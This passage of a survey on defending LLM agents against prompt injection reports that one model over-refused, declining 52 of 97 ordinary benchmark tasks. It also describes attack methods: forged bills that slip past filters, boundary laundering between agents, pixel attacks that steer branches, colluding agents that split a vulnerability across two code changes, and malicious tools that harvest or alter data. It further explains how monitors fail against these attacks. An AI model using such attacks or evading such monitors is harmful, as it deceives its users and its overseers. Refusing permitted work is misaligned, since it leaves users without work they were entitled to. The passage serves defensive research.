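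A policy can leak information even when it blocks a call. Suppose an injected instruction makes the bookkeeping agent try to open a file about planned redundancies, and the software refuses because the file is confidential. The agent hasn't read the file, but it now knows that the file exists, and a later email to an outsider could reveal this. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes this route and explains why ordinary labels miss it. A blocked call returns no data, so there is no value to carry a label from the refusal to the email.

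An attacker who can trigger many refusals can gradually learn what the company protects. This is a practical case of the noninterference theorem's exception for runs that don't finish. It is also a problem for systems that help agents recover, such as APPA, whose refusals list what is missing. That list is useful to an uncompromised agent but could also inform an attacker who has taken the agent over. SecureClaw's standard replies reveal less, but the planner still receives notice that the request failed and a general reason.

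Chinaei proposes recording each refusal as an event and linking the next tool call to it. A policy can then block an outgoing email that follows a refused read, even if the email contains no labelled secret. In the one test scenario that depended on a refusal, this stopped an attack that simpler tracking missed. That result shows the idea can work, but not how often it would interrupt honest agents. Since the software can't detect whether the refusal affected the agent's next step, it may block a harmless email that comes next. It may also fail to link a later call that depends on the refusal only through the agent's memory of it.

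### Requests to follow a document

In some tasks, the user wants an outsider's text to determine what the agent does. AgentDojo's banking tasks include paying a bill according to a file, and reading a file and following its instructions exactly. FIDES blocks the payment in these tasks, as designed, because reading the file makes the context untrusted and the policy forbids payments in an untrusted context.

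Randori can complete some of these tasks by endorsing the file's contents. The only two attacks that succeeded against it, in 1,296 attacked runs with three models, were also on these tasks. Both were runs of the same test case, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment as a file directed and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed the user's instructions correctly. Without endorsement, Randori blocks both the attack and the genuine payment. CaMeL's original evaluation included a successful attack of this type, and its developers placed such cases outside the threats they aimed to stop.

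A fixed plan gives little protection if it is general enough to allow many different actions. When CaMeL ran without policies, one request asked it to follow the instructions in a file, and its planner wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. The file's contents determined which branches ran. The program never changed, so the agent kept its control-flow integrity, but an attacker who controlled the file could choose almost any action. Two attacks succeeded this way.

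The user can reduce the danger by delegating less. They could ask the agent to pay the amounts listed in the file, up to €2,000 each, to suppliers in the register, instead of telling it to follow the file. The software can enforce those limits, so a false file could at most cause wrong payments to known suppliers. But the user can write such a request only if they already know roughly what instructions the file will contain.

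## Tasks that cannot be planned before the data is read

Suppose a third supplier, an internet provider, emails the bookkeeping company this week. The attachment contains no bill, only a notice that the bill is on the provider's customer portal and that the portal will email a login code to anyone who signs in. To pay the provider, the agent has to do several things that the user never mentioned:

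1. Sign in to the portal with the company's username and password.
2. Read the company's email again to find the code.
3. Enter the code and download the bill.
4. Pay it.

No one is attacking the agent in this example. The user wants the week's invoices paid, and a human bookkeeper would follow the notice without hesitation.

An agent that runs the eight-line program from the earlier section can't follow the provider's instruction to log in to a portal. If the proxy model classifies the email as having no invoice attached, the program skips the provider. Otherwise, the program uses the model to look for an amount in text that contains none. The program has no line that opens a portal, so no sequence in $T(P)$ includes a login. Control-flow integrity prevents the provider, as well as an attacker, from adding a login to the plan.

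The software could run the planner again after a failure, but the planner would need information about what went wrong. Passing it the notice would expose it to untrusted data, and if it were told only that line 5 failed, it would have to guess the cause. The proxy model could pick a reason, such as "the bill is on a portal", from a short list, but the developer would have to anticipate portals.

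Another kind of guard lets the agent read its email but removes any instructions written by outsiders. This also fails, because it removes the notice, which is an outsider's instruction to sign in to a website and type in a code. Many phishing emails contain the same instruction. The agent is left with an attachment that doesn't state the amount or where to find it.

### A benchmark made of such tasks

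Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, published a benchmark in February in which every task has this structure. The agent has to change its plan in response to something it reads, and it can't finish without following at least one helpful instruction from outside. The tasks are also longer than those in AgentDojo:

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Attack cases | 629 | 560 |
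| Average steps per task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Average applications per task | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Average tools available | 20 | 33 |
| Tasks that need replanning | 6 | 60 |

The tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub, and everyday chores. The environment responds to the agent's actions, so an agent can request an invoice through a web form and then receive it by email. The simulated bank emails a code before it approves any payment over $500. Other surprises include a missing folder and a conflict between two versions of code.

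Some of the helpful instructions look much like attacks. In one email, a friend of the user reports a broken light bulb, asks for a replacement, and gives her own username and password to pay for it. The actual attacks appear only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a web page. AgentDojo's attacks are less carefully placed. One is in the main text of a woman's personal website, where a defence can't easily tell whether she wrote it herself.

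### What the defences did to ordinary work

Two of the defences that Li and colleagues tested allow some replanning. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use, and it can revise them as the task goes on. Ordinary code enforces the rules. DRIFT starts with a plan of the expected tool calls and limits on their arguments. If the agent departs from the plan, a language model judges whether the new call fits the user's request. The table shows the percentage of AgentDyn tasks completed when there were no attacks.

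| Agent model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 0 | 6.7 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 | 0 | 25.0 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 0 | 3.3 | 11.7 |

One task is worth 1.7 percentage points, so DRIFT's apparent gain with Llama is a single task. The other differences are much larger.

Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble writing accurate rules for so many tools. Its mistakes built up over a long run until it blocked nearly everything the agent still needed. Even a low rate of mistakes matters more in longer tasks. If a defence wrongly blocked 5% of necessary calls and every such block ended the task, about 84% of 3.5-step tasks would survive, but only 69% of 7.1-step tasks:

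$$0.95^{3.5} \approx 0.84, \qquad 0.95^{7.1} \approx 0.69.$$

Length alone also makes tasks harder. An undefended GPT-4o agent under attack completed all its two-step tasks but only 23.6% of those with more than ten steps.

Filters that remove injected text did badly, as the internet provider's notice would suggest. With ProtectAI, a classifier trained to detect injections, each of the four agents in the table completed at most one task. With PIGuard, they each completed between two and seven. A third filter, PromptGuard2, flagged less, and GPT-4o completed 60.0% of the tasks with it when there was no attack. Under attack this fell to 20.8%, because the filter discards a tool's whole output when it detects an injection. Even so, 27.2% of the attacks succeeded.

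Li and colleagues deliberately chose old models for the table because they suspect that newer ones have trained on the standard attack text, which would make any defence look good. They also report results for newer models, which still lose utility when the defences are added. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defence, 28.3% with DRIFT, 16.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. GPT-5.1 completed 61.7% without a defence and one of the 60 tasks with DRIFT.

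It isn't obvious that the defences are worth using with these newer models against the attacks tested. DRIFT reduced the attack success rate for Sonnet 4.5 from only 0.9% to 0.2%, while lowering its utility by 43 points. Attacks that Li and colleagues adapted to each scenario succeeded more often, at 3.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% for GPT-5.1. They consider their attacks weak against recent models, so a determined attacker would presumably do better. DRIFT was much more useful for GPT-4o, where it cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 0.8%.

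### Reading CaMeL's zero

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested, with or without attacks. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program. That explanation is plausible, but the result needs careful interpretation.

To begin with, they selected every task because it needs replanning. If a share $q$ of a company's tasks need it, then

$$U = (1 - q)\,U_{\text{fixed}} + q\,U_{\text{replan}},$$

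where $U$ is the utility over all the company's tasks, $U_{\text{fixed}}$ the utility on tasks that the agent can plan in advance, and $U_{\text{replan}}$ the utility on the rest. AgentDojo has a $q$ of about 0.06 and AgentDyn has a $q$ of 1. Neither number is an estimate for a real office. The bookkeeping company could get one by counting how many of last month's invoices needed an unexpected step.

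A score of exactly zero is also a little surprising, because a planner could guess that a large payment may need an emailed code and write a branch for it before reading any data. Tool Filter, a defence in which the agent chooses its tools before it sees any data, still completed 8.3% of the tasks with GPT-4o.

Missing documentation might explain the difference, because CaMeL's planner needs descriptions of what each tool returns. Li and colleagues report using the official code for every defence, but do not say whether they added such descriptions or wrote security policies for the new tools. The code they had published by March 2026 listed six defences but not CaMeL, which they have since added.

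If the descriptions were missing, the planner would have had to guess field names, and many programs would have crashed even on predictable tasks. Ma and colleagues, who also tested on AgentDyn, left CaMeL out because it would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. The result of zero therefore shows that CaMeL failed in this set-up, but it is weaker evidence about a fixed plan whose author knows the tools well.

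The test also did not allow a simple remedy, which is to ask the user. Agents often stopped for confirmation when they met an unexpected step, such as a request for a login code, so Li and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling them to complete everything without asking. This makes sense for an automated benchmark, but the bookkeeping company might be happy to have someone fetch one bill by hand.

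### Writing the branches in advance

Many of AgentDyn's surprises are of a familiar kind. The planner can't know whether a particular supplier uses a portal, but it can know that some suppliers do. It could add a branch to the bookkeeping program:

```python
if ask_proxy("Is the bill on a customer portal?", text, bool):
    supplier = ask_proxy("Which supplier is this?", text, Supplier)
    session = start_login(portal_address(supplier))
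    email = latest_email(sender=portal_sender(supplier))
    code = ask_proxy("Find the login code", email, Code)
    text = download_bill(session, code)
```

The planner writes these lines without reading the notice. `portal_address` looks up the website in the company's supplier register. If the program took the address from the notice instead, a forged notice could make it send the company's password to an attacker's website.

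Foerster and colleagues tested this approach in January 2026 on agents that operate a computer. They argue that individual screens vary endlessly but that the situations an agent may meet are fairly predictable. In their method, NOVA, the planner builds each step of the program from three parts:

1. **Observe.** A model without power to act describes the current screen.
2. **Verify.** A second call to such a model compares the description with a condition that the planner wrote in advance, such as being on the login page, and returns true or false.
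3. **Act.** The interpreter follows the matching branch and clicks or types.

Much of the benefit comes from telling the planner what to expect. Its system prompt covers common routines, such as closing cookie notices and recovering from a failed click. With a generic prompt and no verification step, a small agent solved 18.3% of 60 tasks within three attempts. With NOVA, it solved 58.3%. The average program also grew from 72 lines to 213, and roughly half of a NOVA program is fallbacks that don't run.

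The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in browsers, office programs and other desktop software. Without isolation, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 139 of them (37.7%). OSWorld counts 30 tasks as solved by default, which leaves 109. The main test of the isolated agent also used 109 tasks, so it seems to measure how much of the original performance survives isolation. The isolated agent solved 28.4% of the 109 on its first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts.

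If the attempts had been independent, five of them would have solved

$$1 - (1 - 0.284)^5 \approx 81\%$$

of the tasks. The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that some tasks defeat the planner nearly every time. The five-attempt figure also assumes that someone can pick out the attempt that worked. That may be fine for changing a font, but if the first attempt pays the wrong account, a correct second attempt doesn't bring the money back.

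The paper claims an improvement of up to 19% for small models. That figure appears to compare three attempts with isolation to one without. On first attempts alone, the isolated version of the small agent UI-TARS solved 51 tasks, compared with 60 for the ordinary version. This is a fairly small loss for an agent whose planner has no access to the screen.

Isolation used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many and solved about the same share of the 60 tasks within five attempts. Writing the whole plan at once therefore uses far fewer tokens, as long as the planner is good at anticipating problems. Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks. GPT-5 solved the most, 12, while weaker planners tended to leave out the fallback branches.

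Every extra branch is another point where untrusted data can pick the path, which is called branch steering. Foerster and colleagues tried two checks against it, and attacks got past both. The first check compares what the model reports seeing with the web page's code. It stopped a fake cookie notice in one type of advertisement, where the page's code contained the word "Advertisement", but not in another type without that label. The second check has another model review the first model's answer, which raises token use to 6.57 times the undefended level. An attacker got past it by changing an advertisement's pixels so that the first model gave plausible reasons for clicking in the wrong place.

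The portal branch has the same weakness, because anyone who sends a convincing notice can make the agent start a login. The address comes from the supplier register, so the likely result is only a wasted login. The branch would be far more dangerous if the notice supplied the address.

Some tasks depend so much on unread data that no amount of planning can prepare useful branches for them in advance. Foerster and colleagues name dependence on data as the main constraint on their approach, and vague tasks force the planner to prepare for many more situations. A planner can prepare for a login code, because login codes all work in much the same way, but it can't prepare in any useful detail for an email in which a colleague lists five unrelated jobs.

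### Granting permissions during the task

The alternative is to let the agent read the notice and propose the login itself, then decide whether to permit it. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) proposes a system that does this. In one of its motivating examples, which is close to the bookkeeping case, a website emails a one-time code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page.

Before the agent starts, a language model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions writes a set of permissions. Each covers a tool, the effect it may have, where its arguments may come from, the stage of the task at which it may run, and how many times. Ordinary code then checks every call the agent proposes:

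- If a permission covers the call, the tool runs.
- If the call breaks a rule, such as one about where a recipient must come from, the code blocks it and records the attempt.
- If no permission covers the call, an isolated language model reviews whether the user's task needs it. An approved permission goes back to the code, which checks the call again.

The code tracks permissions with a Petri net, a diagram in which actions use up tokens. A payment needs the right token, which only a trusted source can create. Text from a tool can't create one, so no email can authorise a payment by itself. Using up the token also prevents repeat transfers, so it would stop the second payment to the printer if the permissions allowed only one payment per invoice.

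For the internet provider, the agent would read the notice and propose opening the portal. The initial permissions probably wouldn't cover this, so the reviewer would have to judge whether paying the week's invoices requires it. If the reviewer approves, the same permission can cover later calls of that kind without another review, within limits on arguments and number of uses. This takes less time than having a model judge each call. In the team's timed runs, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

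With Qwen3-Max on AgentDojo, ToolFence lowered the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, and utility without attacks fell by only 2 points. Just six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning, so it is the wrong benchmark for testing whether permissions granted along the way are useful, even though the result looks much better than a fixed plan's. Li, Cao and Xiao also tested ToolFence against poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memory and attacks spread over many steps. They cite AgentDyn but don't include it among their four benchmarks, so the login code example remains untested.

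Attackers can also target the reviewer, because it has to decide whether an unplanned step is necessary, and the reason for the step usually comes from the untrusted data. An attacker can't create a permission directly, but might get the agent to propose a step that looks necessary. For example, a forged notice could make opening a new portal seem part of paying a bill. The limits on arguments would then have to stop the agent from using an address from the notice. Progent and DRIFT can also adjust during a task, but both lost most of their utility on AgentDyn's tasks with GPT-5.1, so the ability to adjust doesn't guarantee that a defence preserves utility.

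### How much the user leaves to the data

Both approaches would work better if the user specified more at the outset. Ma and colleagues measured how much the level of detail in a request affects attacks. They sorted user tasks into three groups. A fully specified request names the action and all its details, such as a new address to put on file. A param-open request names the action but leaves details to the data, such as an instruction to pay the week's invoices. An action-open request leaves the action itself to the data, such as an instruction to do everything on an online to-do list.

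They then attacked agents in each group with AutoDojo, which rewrites its injections to suit the agent and its defence:

1. A language model looks at a ranked list of earlier injections and how often each succeeded, and suggests why some failed.
2. It writes one new injection, usually by changing or combining earlier ones.
3. The software places the injection in the agent's data and counts how many user tasks it hijacks:

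$$S(x) = \sum_{c \in \mathbb{C}} \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent carries out the attack in case } c \text{ with injection } x].$$

4. The injection joins the list, and the loop repeats six times in the standard set-up.

Telling the model why attempts failed and how the defence had scored them reduced its success rate against PIGuard from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent was less likely to follow.

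Attacks worked best on action-open requests, even with AgentDojo's fixed attack text. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Action open | Parameters open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence, fixed attack | 87.5 | 63.9 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence, fixed attack | 83.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ProtectAI, AutoDojo | 20.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

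In action-open cases, the user tells the agent to act on whatever a document contains, so an injection can pass as ordinary content, which a filter for instructions is not designed to remove. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard in 54.2% of these cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones.

In an example with a less open request, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The PIGuard filter removed nearly all of the fixed attack text. When AutoDojo replaced that text with a normal-looking bill for 0.01, including a payee account and a note that the payment destination had changed, PIGuard let every line through and the agent paid the attacker. PIGuard also left agents unable to finish most AgentDyn tasks, so it can block a legitimate instruction to sign in and still let a forged bill through.

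Progent, DRIFT and ROPE were exceptions to the pattern. Their attack success rates stayed at or below 11% in every group, whichever attack Ma and colleagues used. ROPE, which several of the same researchers designed, blocks a sensitive argument unless its value comes from the user. AutoDojo still more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on all three main models, for example from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues connect this increase with the language model that DRIFT consults during the run, since an attacker can try to persuade that model. ToolFence's reviewer may be open to similar attempts.

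The exception is less encouraging than it sounds, because for many action-open requests Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read data, since nothing in the request justifies permitting others. An attacker's payment then fails, but so would a genuine payment on the user's to-do list. On AgentDojo, DRIFT reduced utility by 18 points for GPT-4o-mini and about 25 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7. On AgentDyn, both models that Ma and colleagues tested scored below 7% utility with Progent. They report that ROPE was the only defence to resist the fixed attack there without a large loss of utility.

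The evidence for this pattern comes from few tasks. Only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks that Ma and colleagues used are action-open, which gives 24 attack cases. AgentDyn has 12 such tasks, and the results there are mixed. In shopping and GitHub tasks, attacks again succeeded most often when the user left the action open. In everyday chores, more than 66% of attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini in each of the three groups. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent read much the same outside content in all three, however precise the request was.

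An agent may be unable to plan a whole task in advance even when the request is precise. Ma and colleagues classed 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified, but all 60 need replanning. For example, a user can name the supplier, the amount and the account, but the bank may still require a code that it sends by email before it releases the money.

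## Passing data between many tools and agents

Suppose the company divides the bookkeeping job among several agents. A files agent reads the emails and invoices, a payments agent has access to the bank, and an orchestrator receives the user's request and hands out the work. Each agent has its own planner, proxy model and fixed program, but the agents still have to pass information to each other, so this setup may be less safe than a single protected agent.

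In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) argues that individually authorised actions can combine to cause harm, and that a defence at one component can miss an attack that travels through another.

### Three protected agents that fail together

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. An orchestrator can call a database agent, which reads a company's records, and a notification agent, which sends emails and Slack messages. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The run goes like this:

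1. The orchestrator's planner writes a program that gets the applicants' information from the database agent, has the proxy model summarise it and asks the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent runs its query. The output, including the planted instruction, goes into a variable that neither planner has read.
3. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into the text of its request to the notification agent.
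4. The notification agent treats that text as its user's request. Its planner reads all of it and writes a program with an extra line, which emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs as without the attack. The notification agent also followed its program, but its planner had written that program after reading the attacker's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when another agent receives it as a request.

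The bookkeeping company would have the same problem if its orchestrator ran these two lines:

```python
invoices = files_agent("List this week's invoices and payment details")
payments_agent(f"Pay these invoices: {invoices}")
```

If the demand for €4,800 gets into the list, the payments agent's planner treats it as part of its user's request. With a single protected agent, the demand could reach only a model without tools.

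Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks. In an earlier attack called OMNI-Leak, text planted in public data gets a database agent to open a private database. When the agents ran CaMeL, the attack failed in all five trials, because the text reached the database agent as a tool output and couldn't add a query to its program.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Agents can also be arranged in a tree, where the user talks only to the agent at the top. Every other agent has one parent, which calls it like a tool and acts as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each agent has it.

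The proof assumes that the agents are reasonably flexible. For any tool, some request must lead the agent to call it and return the result. For any two tools, some request must lead the agent to call one and use its output in a call to the other. Other agents count as tools here. Let $A$ be the agent that has the untrusted tool:

- If $A$ has a child, some request makes $A$ call the tool and put the output into its request to the child. The child then plans from untrusted data.
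- If $A$ has a parent, some request makes the parent get the tool's output from $A$ and call $A$ again with a request that contains it. This time $A$ plans from untrusted data.

In a tree of two or more agents, $A$ must have a child or a parent, so at least one of these cases applies. In the earlier notation, a planner writes its program as $P = \pi(u, d)$, and the guarantee holds because the untrusted data $e$ is not an input. For a child agent, the request is a message $m$ from its parent. If that message depends on $e$, then

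$$P_{\text{child}} = \pi(m(e),\ d),$$

and untrusted data has become an input to a planner.

The result shows that a dangerous request exists, but it does not show that users make such requests often. An orchestrator that never passed on a tool's output would be safe, but it could not be used to pay invoices.

### A separate channel for data

The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each call to another agent into a message and a set of variables:

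```python
payments_agent(
    message="Pay every invoice in the variable 'invoices'.",
    variables={"invoices": invoices},
)
```

The payments agent's planner reads the message but not the variables. Its program fetches the invoices at run time with a `get_variable` tool and handles them like any other hidden value. The orchestrator's prompt includes an instruction to pass data this way, and the interpreter enforces this by not allowing a message to depend on any tool's output. Values keep their labels when they move between agents, so the payments agent could still apply a rule about accounts from the supplier register.

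This restores control-flow integrity for the whole tree. The user's request determines the orchestrator's program, and the program contains every message the orchestrator can send. Each message determines the program of the agent that receives it, and so on down the tree. Untrusted data can still affect which prepared message an agent sends, so branch steering remains possible.

The rule also applies to trusted tools. If the orchestrator looks up the printer in the supplier register, it can pass the printer's name as a variable but can't mention it in the message. The payments agent's planner may therefore receive less information than would be safe to give it.

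The gap in CaMeL's label tracking, described earlier, is more serious in Multi-CaMeL, which uses the same tracking to check messages between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that a missed dependence could let untrusted data influence another agent's plan. Their guarantee also covers only agents arranged in a tree. If agents share a memory or message each other directly, there may be no single point at which an interpreter can check what passes between them.

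### Attacks on the divided workplaces

To test the repair, Peters-Gill and colleagues made MultiAgentDojo, a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. They divided each workplace's tools among two to four specialised agents and added an orchestrator. In banking, for example, one agent handles transactions, another reads files and a third manages the account's password and personal details. Dividing the tools didn't make ordinary tasks harder, since the models without protection completed an average of 71.7% of them, compared with 71.0% in the original AgentDojo.

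The table shows attack success rates, with 949 attacked cases per model and setting.

| Model | No protection | Each agent protected | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 cases, all through boundary laundering. Nine is a small number, so the case for multi-CaMeL rests more on the proof than on these results. The rate might be higher in practice, because the attack text in the published transcripts is AgentDojo's standard message. An attacker who knew how the company had divided its agents could write something more likely to still work after being passed between them.

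No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model is immune, since the result may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. They point to the public competition described earlier, where attackers who could adapt their attempts had some success against every frontier model tested.

The tests used no policies on data, so they don't show whether multi-CaMeL would stop a forged invoice or a changed account number.

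One published pair of runs also shows how a task can count as complete when the user would disagree. The user asks the system to read Dora's and Eve's websites and send each of them feedback. When each agent is protected separately, the orchestrator copies Dora's web page into its request to the Slack agent, which follows an instruction planted there and sends a link to someone else. With multi-CaMeL, a similar attack fails. But the orchestrator's planner writes the feedback before the program fetches either page, and it praises Dora's "clean design and user-friendly interface" although her page contains little besides the attack and her email address. The planner could have had the proxy model write the feedback instead.

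### What the divided plans cost

To test performance on ordinary work, Peters-Gill and colleagues used AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. One task is to list the sensors on a cooling machine that might reveal an overheating compressor. The team removed 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, mostly because the data didn't exist, and kept 112. The table shows by how many percentage points the protections reduced task success.

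| | Average of five models | Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting each agent separately | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| Further cost of multi-CaMeL | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| Total | 24.8 | about 14.3 |

For the two strongest models, the further loss is about one task in 112. Most of the total loss therefore comes from fixing each plan in advance, the difficulty AgentDyn was designed to test. The further loss tends to be smaller for stronger models, though five models are too few to establish a reliable trend.

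The results for Fable 5 on MultiAgentDojo are harder to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks. Without protection, it completed about 67 of the tasks, so at least some refusals must have happened in protected runs, where they would make the protection seem to reduce task completion more than it does.

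Dividing the work between agents also creates a new way to fail, even without an attacker. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The parent agent had written its program before seeing the answer, and it continued as though the data were correct. A files agent that found no new invoices might return last week's, and the payments agent would then pay them again. The orchestrator's program could prevent this by checking the dates, but only if the planner had included that check in advance.

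### Passing summaries to the planner

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing attacks and defences in multi-agent systems, includes a looser form of separation. A proxy model reads each tool's output and writes a short summary, which the planner reads before choosing its next call. The proxy's instructions are to ignore any commands in the output, copy only plain facts such as file names and numbers, and add a warning if something looks suspicious. This planner could react to a notice that a bill is on a customer portal, whereas CaMeL's planner never sees the notice.

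This design gives up control-flow integrity because an injection that takes over the proxy model can reach the planner, as with the cleaned text and short hints described earlier. Even a proxy model that follows its instructions would pass on a false account number for the printer, because a number is a plain fact.

ORBIT can test indirect prompt injection, but the published experiments cover other threats: users who make harmful requests, a compromised agent and agents that collude. They therefore don't show how well summaries stop indirect prompt injection, which separation is meant to prevent. The table gives results for teams of GPT-5.4 agents fixing several bugs in the same software project, with 50 runs for each attack and defence.

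| Defence | Attack success, one compromised agent | Attack success, colluding agents | Bugs fixed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Summaries from a proxy model | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |

Summaries were the only defence that measurably worsened the agents' ordinary work. Hagag and colleagues found that on the same tasks, the share of bugs the agents fixed was 9.2 percentage points lower with summaries than without, with a margin of about five points either way. They attribute this to details lost in the summaries. Programming depends on exact text, so the loss might be smaller for invoices, where a few fields contain most of the information.

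Summaries may have made the compromised agent less successful, but the difference for colluding agents could easily be due to chance. This defence isn't well suited to either threat, because the harmful instructions are in the agents' own prompts rather than in a tool's output.

### Harm that no single action contains

The monitor and the guardian in the table are language models that score each message and tool call and block the suspicious ones. The monitor judges each action in isolation, while the guardian also uses the agent's earlier actions. Both worked well against one compromised agent but made no measurable difference to collusion.

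In one of the collusion tasks, for example, an agent moves some code for opening files into a new function and leaves out the check on which files it may open, with a comment that other code handles this. A second agent then calls the function without adding the check. Together, the two changes let outsiders open files that should be off limits, but each could pass for ordinary programming.

A predictive guard might do better because it checks consequences, but it would need information about the other agent's change. Suppose the company has two payments agents, one for Monday's emails and one for Thursday's, and the printer's invoice arrives on both days. Each agent's guard predicts a single payment, which satisfies the policy of paying every invoice once, so the company pays twice. To catch the duplicate, the company would need a check that covers both agents, such as a payment gateway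 that keeps a list of paid invoice numbers.

Dividing the work can also weaken a model's own resistance to harmful requests. Hagag and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B harmful tasks in a web browser. It carried out 17% of them when working alone and 36% when an orchestrator passed the work to specialised agents. GPT-5.4 carried out 3% in both arrangements, so the effect depends on the model. All of these attacks used fixed templates, and Hagag and colleagues expect this to make the defences look better than they are.

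### Tools that insert themselves into a task

A fixed plan also depends on truthful tool descriptions. In February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues described in *Les Dissonances* how an attacker can get an agent to use a malicious tool by describing it as an aid to another tool. Developers often import whole bundles of tools written by other people, and a malicious one can go unnoticed among them.

In one example from Li and colleagues, a genuine tool looks up financial news using a company's stock market symbol, such as AAPL for Apple. They wrote a second tool, described as converting company names into symbols. The agent called it before looking up the news, even though the model could produce the symbols without it. The second tool's description contains no command, and the tool can work exactly as described. But whoever runs it learns which companies the user is interested in, and can return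 the wrong symbol.

Harvesting means taking other tools' data, and polluting means altering it. In one example of polluting, a tool offers to format YouTube searches. When a user searches for a certain presidential candidate, the tool changes the query to look for a scandal about that candidate. The change happens on the attacker's server, so the code that the developer installs looks harmless. Some toolkits also load their tools' descriptions from a server when the agent starts, which lets an attacker change them after a review.

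The wording of a tool's description can also affect whether an agent chooses it. When an agent running on Qwen2.5 had both a Google search tool and a malicious one described as optimised for quick answers, it chose the malicious tool in all 30 searches.

To find out how many genuine tools are open to this, Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord. For each tool, Chord writes a malicious helper, gives an agent a suitable task, and checks whether the agent calls the helper and whether the helper can take or alter data. The agent called the helper for 75% of 66 tools from two popular collections. Harvesting worked for 72% of those and polluting for 68%:

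$$0.75 \times 0.72 = 0.54, \qquad 0.75 \times 0.68 = 0.51.$$

Each attack therefore worked for slightly more than half of the tools. These figures apply once a developer has installed a malicious helper, and don't measure how often developers do this. Li and colleagues also report that the existing defences they tried were ineffective.

Suppose one of the bookkeeping agent's tools is described as formatting account numbers for the bank. A planner could reasonably add it to the program before reading any invoices. Every run would then follow the plan and preserve control-flow integrity, even while the tool's owner collected the suppliers' account numbers and occasionally returned a different one. A simulator that relied on the tool's description would predict the supplier's own number, correctly formatted.

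Labels could help with both problems. A confidentiality label could stop the software from sending account numbers to an owner without permission to read them. An integrity label could stop a payment to the altered number, but only if the software treats the tool itself as untrusted. If the software based the label only on the tool's input, a number from the supplier register would still count as trusted after the tool had changed it.

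### Faults that appear only in a chain

Tools that aren't malicious can also be dangerous in combination. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is a sensible part of the job, but together they let text from a stranger run as a program on the user's machine.

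Their system, ChainFuzzer, looks for such chains in existing agent applications:

1. It scans each tool's code for inputs that can reach a risky operation, such as running a command or querying a database.
2. It works backwards to find other tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model discards chains that make no sense as a task.
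3. It writes a user request that should make the agent call the tools in the right order, and revises the request until it works five times in a row.
4. It plants a harmful payload in the request or in outside data and checks whether the payload reaches the risky operation. If the agent's model refuses, it tries other forms of the payload.

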